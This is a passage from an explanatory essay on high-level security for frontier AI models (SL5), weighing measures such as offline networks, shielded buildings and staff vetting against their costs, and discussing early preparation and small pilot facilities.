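| Offline networks, shielded buildings, hardware caps on output | Years of construction, harder collaboration | Mainly against states |
| Travel limits, intensive vetting, living on site | Lost privacy, harder recruitment | Mainly against states |

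The measures against states are the hardest to judge. For a chatbot with open equivalents a few months behind, they probably cost more than the protection is worth. The case is much stronger for a model that can automate AI research, the main use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind for SL5. They expect such a model to create more value inside the company than through customers, so cutting it off from the internet would sacrifice less revenue. Isolation could still make training across several sites impractical, and a company in a close race might not accept that.

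Nevo's essay and the SL5 Task Force both suggest that companies plan buildings and order hardware early, but put off the rules that disrupt daily work until a model justifies them. If construction takes three years and putting the measures into effect takes another six months, a company that waits for a clear threat is exposed for three and a half years, while one that has prepared is exposed for six months. Nevo's essay argues that these preparations wouldn't in themselves slow AI progress.

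The option still costs money, and a company may never use it. Controls that nobody has used under real conditions may also fail when the company switches them on. Nevo's essay proposes small pilot facilities that would run finished models but not train them from scratch. These facilities would test the technology and train staff at a lower cost, and could take in a model found to be dangerous only after training.
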